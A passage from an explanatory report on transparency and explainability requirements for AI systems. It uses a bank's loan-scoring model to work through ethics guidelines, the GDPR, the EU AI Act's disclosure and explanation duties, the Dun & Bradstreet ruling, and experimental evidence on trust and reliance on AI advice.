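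ISO/IEC would count most of the aspects in the table as transparency information. Balasubramaniam and colleagues conclude that transparency and explainability can be difficult to distinguish clearly in practice. Their method probably adds to the difficulty, because they applied a definition of explainability to guidelines on transparency. As a result, whatever an organisation promised to tell people became an aspect "to be explained". For example, one organisation promised to communicate its systems' inputs, capabilities, purpose and limitations clearly to customers. The researchers coded all four as aspects of an explanation, but the organisation could keep that promise with a good data sheet. The figure of 13 out of 14 is more reliable, since it reflects where the organisations themselves put explainability.

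The guidelines also connect transparency and explainability with other qualities. The researchers interpret them as saying that understandability and traceability help make a system transparent and explainable, and that transparency supports trustworthiness, auditability and fairness. One organisation pointed out that transparency can conflict with privacy. Security, accuracy, integrity and interpretability appear in the same passages, but the organisations didn't state how they relate to transparency. Engineers can use these links to elicit requirements. For example, a bank that promises more transparency should ask its privacy officer what information this might expose.

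The study is limited by its sample, since nearly all the organisations were Finnish. The researchers saw no significant differences between them and the three global companies, but three is too few to rule any out. A more important limit is that the study draws on published guidelines, which, as Balasubramaniam and colleagues acknowledge, don't necessarily reflect what happens inside an organisation. We therefore can't tell from it whether any of the 16 ever explained a decision to a customer. The group also condensed its findings into a template for writing requirements, and evaluated the results with practitioners in a 2023 article, also called *Transparency and explainability of AI systems*.

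### Marking what a sentence leaves open

One of the 16 organisations promises to tell its customers "in a clear and understandable way where, why, and how" it has used AI. This is a good commitment by the standards of AI ethics guidelines because it specifies who should be informed and suggests a level of quality. The bank could adopt it for its loan scoring.

A refused applicant may never become a customer, so saying that "customers" should be told can leave out the people with the most to ask. It also leaves out the loan officers and the auditor. If the bank wants to include any of these groups, it has to name them.

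It is even less clear what the bank should tell them. "Why" could mean why the model refused this application or why the bank uses a model. If it means the latter, "because it lets us answer within a day" is a complete answer. "How" could mean how the model scores applications in general or how it produced one particular score. Depending on these readings, the sentence is a demand for transparency, explainability or both, so the engineer should ask the person who proposed it both the information question and the reasons question.

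The sentence doesn't specify when the bank should tell people that it uses AI. It refers to AI that the bank has already used, which suggests telling them afterwards, but applicants who would prefer a bank that doesn't use a model to score them need to know before they apply. The bank could explain its reasons in every refusal letter or only on request. Explaining them only on request would cost less but miss applicants who don't know they can ask.

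The bank still has no agreed measure of how well customers should understand, only the words "clear and understandable". The sentence also doesn't specify whether a letter, an officer or a piece of software should explain.

Some guidelines are more specific. The expert group's assessment list includes the question of whether an organisation can trace which model or rules led to a decision. An auditor could use this question almost unchanged, by picking 100 past refusals and asking the bank to produce the version of the model behind each. Questions about records tend to be easier to test than questions about understanding, because the auditor can check a record without involving the applicant.

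### Are principles too vague to build from?

Critics of the guidelines argue that this openness makes them useless to developers, or even harmful. The Council of Europe's review found that the documents agree on generic principles but "sharply disagree" about what to do in practice. If a sentence permits several readings, a company can choose the least demanding one and claim to have complied. The bank, for example, could claim to be transparent by adding "we use AI in some of our services" to page nine of its terms and conditions. Floridi and Cowls worry that organisations could treat whole documents in a similar way, shopping in a "market for principles" for the set they like best. Jobin and colleagues report the suspicion that companies issue guidelines partly to avoid regulation.

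Defenders reply that principles are inputs for others, who later write the laws, standards and requirements. Floridi and Cowls offer their framework for this use. The EU expert group followed its guidelines with the assessment list, and the OECD has written guidance to help enterprises implement its principles together with its rules on responsible business conduct. Leaving the details out also makes sense because the OECD's principle has to cover chatbots, loan scoring and medical diagnosis, and no single addressee or pass mark would suit all three.

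The reply is convincing about what principles are for, but it holds only if somebody takes the later step. Balasubramaniam and colleagues wrote in 2022 that studies of how organisations define these requirements in practice were still rare. Even the assessment list, which is much more specific than the guidelines behind it, doesn't set a number of users who have to understand a decision. Organisations also assess themselves, so the quality of their answers depends on the tests they choose to run.

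Some differences between guidelines are conflicts that refinement can't remove. If one text supports the auditor's request for training data and another supports the bank's refusal, the bank has to decide which to follow. The bank makes best use of a guideline by recording, for each sentence it adopts, how it interpreted the sentence, which stakeholders agreed to that interpretation, what requirement resulted, and what it left out. An auditor can then test the requirement and challenge the interpretation, which is hard to do if the bank merely cites the OECD.

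## What European law requires to be disclosed and to be explained

Two EU laws make parts of these voluntary principles binding. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over the personal data that organisations process about them. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Both laws require disclosure and explanation, sometimes in the same sentence, so an engineer has to separate the two kinds of requirement before writing a specification.

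The AI Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The bank in the loan example is both, because it trained the model it uses. If it had bought the model, the seller would be the provider.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are either for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III or connected with the products in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use.

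### Article 13: information for deployers

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that deployers can understand.

Most of what the instructions must contain is disclosure, which a provider could supply without explaining any individual score. The provider must identify itself and state the system's purpose, its accuracy and robustness in testing, and the circumstances that could make it risky. Where appropriate, it must also describe how the system performs for particular groups and what input data it needs. The instructions must also cover maintenance, expected lifetime and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs.

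Three items come closer to explanation. The provider must describe any technical capabilities that help explain the system's output, give deployers information for interpreting the output, and describe the technical measures that help them interpret it when they oversee the system. The first two apply only "where applicable", so a provider whose system can't explain its scores could argue that it has no capability to describe. But the design duty has no such qualifier, so a bank whose officers can't make sense of the scores could still complain that the system breaches Article 13.

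"Interpret" is also a weaker word than "explain". If the instructions state that one in eight applicants with a score of 540 fails to repay (an invented figure), a loan officer can interpret the score without knowing why this applicant received it. *Recital 72* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is more ambitious and says that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, recommends explainability techniques for meeting several points of Article 13, which is sensible, though the article doesn't prescribe any technique. Article 13 is best classed as a disclosure duty with some demands for explanation attached, all of them for the benefit of deployers, and it gives applicants nothing directly.

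### Article 50: notice that AI is involved

Article 50 applies to certain kinds of AI system whether or not they are high-risk. Reed Smith, a law firm, and the European Commission summarise its duties as follows:

- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers of systems that generate content must add machine-readable marks, so that software can detect AI-made or AI-altered material.
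- Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or to biometric categorisation, which sorts people by their bodily features.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that nobody has reviewed or taken editorial control of.

All four require disclosure. A chatbot that is labelled as AI meets the first even if nobody can explain any of its answers. An exception applies where it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI, but Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, describes its scope as limited under the Commission's final guidelines.

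Article 50 probably doesn't cover the loan scoring. Applicants fill in a form and the model scores them in the background, so they never interact with it directly. If the bank used a chatbot to take applications, Article 50 would require that applicants be told they were talking to AI, but not that a different model would decide on their loan.

Article 26(11) covers that second piece of information. According to Taylor Wessing, deployers must tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them. This too requires only disclosure, and a sentence on the application form could be enough.

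### Article 86: explaining a decision

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer for certain decisions that affect them. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

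Article 86 requires the deployer to explain what part the AI system played in reaching the decision and what the "main elements" of that decision were. The first requirement is for disclosure, and the bank could meet it by writing that the model recommends an outcome and a loan officer can overrule it. The second is for reasons, such as three missed payments. Meeting one requirement does not satisfy the other.

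The bank has to explain its own decision, which may differ from the model's recommendation. If the model recommended approval but the officer refused because the payslips looked forged, an analysis of the model would not explain the refusal. A bank that lets officers overrule the model therefore has to record their reasons when they do so.

Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but sets no test for either word. Under Recital 171, reproduced by Springlex, the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, likewise wants explanations that let consumers challenge decisions effectively, which they could not do if the stated reason were invented.

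The Article 86 right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, its practical impact may therefore be limited, as it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. This criticism is strongest for fully automated decisions. When a loan officer makes a real decision with a model's help, the GDPR right may not apply, so Article 86 gives the applicant a right they might otherwise lack.

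### What the GDPR means by "meaningful information"

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what it does with their personal data. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", the significance of the processing and its likely consequences for them. The organisation makes a disclosure when it confirms that it uses automated decision-making and describes the consequences. "The logic involved" is harder to classify as disclosure or explanation, because it could mean how the system works in general or why it made a particular decision about one person.

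Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR use the same words for information that organisations must provide without being asked. When the bank collects data on an application form, it hasn't made a decision yet, so it can only describe the logic in general terms. It can explain a particular refusal only later, and under Article 15 the applicant has to request that explanation.

These rights mainly concern decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and affect someone significantly. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended this category to include credit agencies' scores. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An agency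 therefore can't avoid the duty just because its client sent the refusal.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The CJEU settled what "the logic involved" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

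CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court held that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided the agency had already done enough.

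CK then sued to have the ruling enforced. The Viennese court found clear signs that the agency's information was false, since according to that information her credit standing was very good, while the assessment used against her had indicated the opposite. An expert appointed by the court proposed that the agency disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also proposed that the agency list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Viennese court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

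The CJEU held that CK has a "genuine right to an explanation", both of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in her case. It reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their GDPR rights to express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do fully without understanding the reasons. The provision on "the logic involved" therefore requires an explanation in the sense used here, although it appears in a list of information that organisations have to disclose.

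According to the Court, the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. It must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and it must let the person understand which of their data the organisation used. The organisation must provide this explanation even when the system is complex.

"Actually applied" calls for what ISO/IEC terms a rationale, not just a justification, so an agency can't give a plausible reason that played no part in the score. The Court added that if the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, it would have to explain the procedure and principles behind the real one.

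According to the Court, neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step in the decision is a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". A bank that sent a refused applicant the three million weights of its model would therefore disclose a lot of information but still not meet this duty. The Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. For example, a bank could tell an applicant, "without the three missed payments, we would have approved your loan".

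The applicant still can't check such a sentence, the problem the Viennese expert had tried to solve. The formula and comparison scores might allow a check, but they are hard to understand and may contain secrets or other people's data. The Court did not require organisations to disclose everything on the expert's list. CK can still use her general right of access to check that the data about her are correct, but it may take a court or a regulator to check whether the explanation is faithful.

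The Court's answer on trade secrets makes such a check possible. An organisation that considers some of the information secret must hand it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the information contains other people's personal data. The authority or court can limit what the person receives, but it must not refuse them all information. Austrian law had generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case. Marking the scoring model "confidential" therefore doesn't settle how much the bank must tell a refused applicant about it.

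### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before those rules would have started to apply. Its stated reasons include the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 13, 26 and 86 unchanged, and in Article 50 changed only the paragraph on codes of practice. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The content of these duties is therefore already fixed for anyone writing requirements, even where the date has moved.

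| Provision | Who owes it to whom | Kind of demand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisation to the people whose data it uses, unasked | Disclosure, with a general explanation of the logic | 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation to the same people, on request | Both | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Mainly disclosure | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
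| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployer to the person it decides about | Disclosure | 2 December 2027 for loan scoring |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Provider or deployer to the people exposed to the AI or its content | Disclosure | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | Both | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |

Providers of content-generating systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

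The starting date of Article 86 is the hardest to establish. The Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, except for one paragraph of Article 6. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial edition of the Act, gives the same date.

However, a refused applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. This point is open to dispute, because Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, is already part of the law. But the amended Article 111 creates another obstacle. If a high-risk system was in service before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. That date, 2 December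 2027, is still in the future, so every loan-scoring system in use today predates it and none can have met this condition yet.

Read literally, Article 111 therefore means that Article 86 has no effect on loan scoring for now. A court might read it more narrowly, because the Omnibus's recital on this grace period concerns the obligations of providers, not the rights of affected people that Article 86 covers. Until a court decides, a bank shouldn't tell applicants that they have a right under Article 86 or assume that they don't.

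Under the same rule, the bank may stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if it keeps its current model and never significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private banks have no such deadline. A bank that retrains its model every year should get legal advice on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

### The unfinished European standards

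The AI Act doesn't define how transparent a system must be to count as "sufficiently transparent". Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. A provider that conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

In 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and its electrical engineering counterpart CENELEC, for these documents. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

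The draft standards on logging, transparency and human oversight form a series called prEN 18229, where "prEN" marks a draft. The part numbers have changed. An earlier overview from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists all three subjects together as Part 1, with accuracy and robustness as Part 2. In March 2026 the Serbian standards institute (ISS) still listed Part 3 as "Transparency and human oversight" in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In Portail Qualité's newer list, Part 1 covers logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. A contract that refers to "prEN 18229-2" could therefore mean accuracy or transparency, depending on its date. It should give the title as well as the number.

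None of the three parts is finished. The logging draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national members comment. DIN, the German standards body, published the human oversight draft in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The transparency part is still in development, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as containing requirements and guidance mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Those organisations are providers, so the standard may not do much to help a deployer decide what to write to a refused applicant.

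To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a standard can skip the final formal vote if the enquiry is positive. They will then address the comments in the next version, not the first. If a reviewer points out that a clause is too vague to test, providers may still have to work with that clause until then.

### What a refused applicant can demand

Suppose the bank's system automatically refuses an application today because its score is too low. The applicant can ask for an explanation under the GDPR. The bank might reply:

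> "We decided on your application automatically. Our model used the details of your income, debts and payment history in the attached list, and gave you a score of 540. We refuse applications that score below 600. You missed three payments in the past twelve months. Without them, your score would have been 620 and we would have approved the loan."

This reply confirms that the decision was automated, identifies the data, describes the procedure and shows what would have changed the result. Naming all 40 of the model's features in the letter would make it less concise, but leaving them out would make it hard to see which data the bank used. Grouping them in the letter and attaching the full list is a reasonable compromise, though the Court didn't prescribe it. The bank must also be able to show a regulator that removing the missed payments raises the score to 620. If one of the features is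 a rating from an outside agency, the applicant may have to ask the agency the same question, as CK did.

If a loan officer had studied the application and made a real decision, the applicant's position would be weaker. The GDPR right to an explanation might not apply, because the decision would no longer be solely automated, and Article 86 probably can't be used yet. The applicant could still ask for a copy of their data and find out, for example, that one of the missed payments belonged to someone else. The EU also has separate consumer credit rules on automated assessments, so the bank should check those before concluding that it owes no explanation.

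In the United States, the duty to give reasons comes from credit law and applies whether a model or a person made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and the reasons must be factors it actually considered. However, the official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. American applicants can therefore get reasons in cases that the GDPR right may not cover, but those reasons may not show what would have changed the outcome.

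## Choosing whom to inform or explain to, and for what purpose

European law settles part of what the bank must provide to a refused applicant, but it leaves open most of what the loan officers and developers need, and how any of them will use an explanation. An explanation that serves one goal can defeat another. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, describe people who ask why they scored badly on a personnel selection test. An honest answer might satisfy them, but it could also let candidates game the test, which would make the test worthless. Similarly, if the bank's letters revealed that closing an unused credit card adds 30 points to a score (an invented figure), some applicants would close a card and get a loan without being any more likely to repay it.

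The bank should therefore choose a purpose before anyone drafts a requirement. After reviewing 79 papers and interviewing 19 practitioners, Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022) recommend a similar order in *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*. The first of their six activities is defining a vision for the system, and the second is analysing the stakeholders. Designing the explanations comes fifth, followed by evaluation.

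### Who holds which aims

Langer and colleagues drew on more than 100 publications to list 29 aims that authors connect with explainability, and assigned them to five classes of stakeholder. Users, such as loan officers and doctors, want systems that are usable and that they can trust to the right degree. Developers want to verify that a system works as intended and to improve its performance. Affected parties, such as loan applicants, want fair and ethical treatment. Deployers want people to accept the system and want it to comply with the law. Regulators want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable when things go wrong.

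The list is a good prompt for interviews but weak evidence of what a particular bank's stakeholders want. Most of the publications only assert that explanations serve an aim. Where a publication didn't say who holds the aim, the researchers assigned it to a stakeholder group themselves, mostly by common sense. Contesting a decision isn't among the 29 aims, so a bank that used the list as a checklist could miss a purpose central to the CJEU's ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

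The names of the classes can also mislead. ISO/IEC TS 6254 gives a loan applicant as an example of an "end user", while Langer and colleagues class applicants as affected parties and loan officers as users. A requirement that mentions only "users" should specify which people the term covers.

Langer and colleagues also distinguish between a system having a property and a person being able to tell whether it does. Explanations mainly help with the latter. An applicant who learns that the model penalises her district can recognise unfair treatment, but the model stays unfair until the developers change it. "Letting an auditor judge whether the scoring is fair" is therefore a better purpose for an explanation than "fairness", and the bank needs a separate requirement for the fairness itself.

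### Justified trust

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl et al., 2026) separates three things that people often call "trust". Perceived trustworthiness is how competent, honest or well-meaning people think a system is. Trust is their overall intention towards it. Trusting behaviour is what they do, such as how much weight they give its output. All three can be high for a bad system, but trust is justified, or warranted, only if the system is about as good as people believe.

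Loan officers need justified trust in the scores to decide whether to use them. Applicants may want the same trust before they choose a bank, and the bank's managers want officers to accept the system. Building justified trust mainly requires disclosing error rates, test results and known limitations, because a clear explanation of one refusal reveals little about how often the model is wrong.

ISO/IEC describe evaluating the trustworthiness of AI systems as the overarching goal of explainability, but they also list "strengthening the confidence in the system" among its objectives. These goals conflict when a system is bad, because an honest evaluation should weaken confidence in it. A bank can test which goal its disclosures serve by giving some officers a sound model and others a deliberately degraded one, with accurate disclosures about each. The disclosures help officers judge the system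 only if officers trust the sound model clearly more than the degraded one.

### Correct reliance on outputs

Even a loan officer who trusts a good model needs to know when to overrule it. ISO/IEC give the example of a doctor who considers overruling an automated diagnosis because it is atypical. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies the possible outcomes by comparing a person's initial decision with the AI's advice and with what the person does after receiving it. The table applies the paper's terms to the loan officer.

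| Officer's own decision | Model's advice | Officer keeps own decision | Officer switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

If the officer and the model agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the officer relied on the model. To measure reliance in this way, the bank has to record the officer's decision before showing the officer the model's score.

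Loan officers may need both transparency and explainability to rely on the model correctly. They can compare the reasons for a score with the application, and use disclosures about where the model tends to err to decide which scores to examine. Success means that officers follow more of the correct scores and overrule more of the wrong ones. Effort also matters at a bank with 80 applications a day. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025) announced an online experiment with 288 participants and an AI-assisted loan approval system. The experiment examined decision accuracy, reliance on the AI and cognitive load (mental effort) as separate outcomes.

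### Contesting a decision

Contesting a refusal is mainly the applicant's purpose, and it requires an explanation that accurately reflects how the model reached it. Applicants also need some disclosure, because they may not know what to challenge if they don't know that a model was involved or what data it used.

A letter written for an applicant who only wants to be approved next time might mention missed payments but omit the applicant's postcode, because few people would move house to change it. If the model discriminated by district, the applicant would not learn from that letter about the factor most worth contesting.

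The bank could test whether its letters help people contest decisions by planting an error in some fictitious files, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else. It would give the files and letters to volunteers and count how many find the error and base their appeal on it. Other files should contain no error, because a letter that prompts everyone to appeal doesn't help people tell a wrong refusal from a correct one.

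ISO/IEC report that users of AI often want to be able to justify their own actions to others. An explanation is therefore only partly useful to the officer who talks to the applicant if the officer understands it but can't pass it on.

### Finding faults

Developers use explanations to find and fix faults. According to Langer and colleagues, many learned classifiers treat irrelevant inputs as relevant, and explanations can help developers notice this or find errors and gaps in the training data. These explanations can be technical, but ISO/IEC warn that end users may not understand technical explanations.

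For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a model that predicts apartment prices in New York. They could see from its weights that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had, so they invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, whose price the model was bound to overestimate. They write that finding such a weakness in a black box, a model whose workings people can't see, would have taken detailed debugging.

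The bank can measure success by planting known faults in test versions of its model and comparing how many the developers find with and without the explanations.

### Audit and accountability

An auditor wants to check whether the bank describes its scoring accurately, and a regulator wants to know who is responsible for a mistake. The bank also has an interest in showing that it complies with the law. Langer and colleagues point out that someone who acts on a wrong output may have had no way of knowing it was wrong, so blaming only that person would ignore the system's part in the mistake.

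This purpose depends mainly on disclosure. The auditor needs the model version, the input data, the error rates, what the officer saw on the screen, and the name of the person who approved the model for use. Explanations become necessary when the auditor asks why refusals cluster in one district. One sign of success would be that two auditors, working separately from the same records, agree on what went wrong in a sample of past cases and who was responsible.

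### Learning about the domain

Sometimes people want to learn about the world from a model. ISO/IEC mention a biologist who discovers new causes of known illnesses through an "explainable" analysis of health data. At the bank, risk managers might want to know which habits precede default.

People who study a bank's credit model to learn why borrowers default need an explanation of the whole model and disclosure of where its data came from. The bank knows how past borrowers repaid, but not how the people it refused would have repaid, so a pattern in the model may reflect the bank's earlier lending policy. Even a faithful explanation describes what the model uses to predict default, not what causes it. The purpose is met when the pattern holds in new data or a separate study confirms it.

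People seem to pick up a simple model's rules. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants who could see a model with only two features soon made estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. The researchers suspect that these participants had absorbed the model's weights, which included $350,000 for every bathroom.

### Do explanations build trust?

Trust is the benefit that people most often claim for transparency and explainability, and it was also the most common reason given in the Finnish guidelines that Balasubramaniam and colleagues studied. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) tested the claim by statistically combining the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis. It found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in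 trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract but weak in the text, and "weak" seems the better word. The results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one system.

Some experiments find a clearer gain. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied a system for Bayesian optimisation, a method that suggests which settings to try next. Trust scores rose with all three explanation formats tested (rules, visual displays and text). Among people who saw rules, the average total on the trust questionnaire rose from 56.4 to 59.9, roughly 0.4 standard deviations. That is a noticeable change in attitude, but the questionnaire doesn't measure whether the system deserved the added trust.

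The amount of information matters as well, at least for people who are disappointed with the result. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) ran a field experiment with 103 learners who graded each other's essays in an online course. Software adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or lenient graders. Each learner was randomly assigned to receive only their grade, the grade and a paragraph on how the software adjusts it, or the grade, the paragraph, and the individual grades and adjustments. The learners then answered questions about understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust in their peers, and Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

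| What the learner saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Averaged over all learners, the amount of information had no significant effect. Among learners who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system about one standard deviation less than the others. This gap disappeared when learners also saw a description of the procedure, but returned when the individual grades were added. Only 30 to 39 learners saw each version, so the finding that a medium amount of information works best needs to be replicated elsewhere.

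In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) found a similar split with a system that detects emotions. Transparency made some participants think the system was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. An average effect near zero can therefore result from opposite effects on different people.

Most refused applicants are probably disappointed too. A bank that wanted only their trust might conclude from Kizilcec's results that it should describe the procedure and withhold the figures. But applicants need those figures to find errors, so the letter that earns the most trust could be the least useful for contesting a refusal.

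### Do people rely on the right outputs?

If explanations help people tell good advice from bad, they should improve decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed options. People who had AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, based on 4,589 participants. A vendor who quoted that figure as the benefit of explanations would be including the benefit of the advice itself.

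The fairer comparison is with people who had the same kind of advice but no explanations. People who also had explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). With a gain that small, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform one without them about 52 or 53 times in 100. The gain was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which Haag could not distinguish statistically from zero, and 0.28 in studies with a high risk.

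Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people catch a model's mistakes. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. All saw the same apartments and, for typical apartments, the same predictions.

People who saw a model with two features and visible weights were best at guessing what it would predict. However, they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who had a black box with eight features, but they didn't act on that confidence.

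People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who didn't. The difference appeared in three of the four experiments and was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, based on the test statistics. The researchers could tell from the weights where the model would fail, but seeing the weights made laypeople less likely to correct it.

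The researchers suspect information overload. The difference did not appear in the experiment where participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the last experiment, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Everyone who saw the message corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. The bank could easily try both measures by asking officers for their own decision first and flagging unusual applications. However, the experiments covered one model and one task, and the participants were online workers, not professionals.

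Hunsicker and colleagues found a similar problem in hiring. Each of their 218 participants rated six job applicants using a CV and a suitability score that supposedly came from an algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected the score. The charts for the wrong scores contained clues to the error, such as a strong negative bar for final grades when the CV showed above-average grades.

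The charts made little difference to how closely people followed accurate scores, but people with charts stayed closer to wrong scores than people without them. They also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 against 2.58 without charts. The charts therefore increased trusting behaviour when it was unwarranted, which is exactly when the explanations should have helped. About 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters, and the main results held when the researchers accounted for this.

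*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a newer preregistered experiment in which appropriate reliance was 61.8% when people received only overall advice from an AI, 63.9% with explanations, and 66.9% with explanations and separate advice for each type of input. This single measure concealed that people had mainly become readier to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Invented figures for the bank show how that can happen. Suppose the model scores 80 of 100 applications correctly, and an officer follows 80% of its scores without being able to tell good ones from bad. The officer correctly follows 64 scores and correctly overrules 4, making 68 correct decisions. If explanations lead the officer to follow 90% of the scores, but still without telling good from bad, correct decisions rise to 74, even though the officer now accepts 18 wrong scores instead of 16. The bank should therefore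 report the share of correct scores followed and the share of wrong scores overruled as separate figures.

The evidence is mixed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI also tended to use its explanations more often, a weak correlation of 0.26, while people who used the underlying evidence more tended to rely on the AI less. Some participants took logical fallacies in the explanations as a warning that the answer might be wrong, which is how explanations are supposed to help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, counts seven positive effects of common interventions on appropriate reliance, five negative effects and six cases with no explicit effect. A bank therefore can't assume that adding explanations will improve its officers' decisions.

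### Are badly chosen explanations to blame?

Defenders of explainability can reply that these experiments discredit only particular kinds of explanation. A list of weights, for example, seems poorly suited to helping someone notice an unusual apartment. Haag makes a similar point with cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the presentation of information suits the task. Haag cites an experiment on medical images in which explanations of why the model gave a result were associated with less mental effort and better performance than explanations of how the model works.

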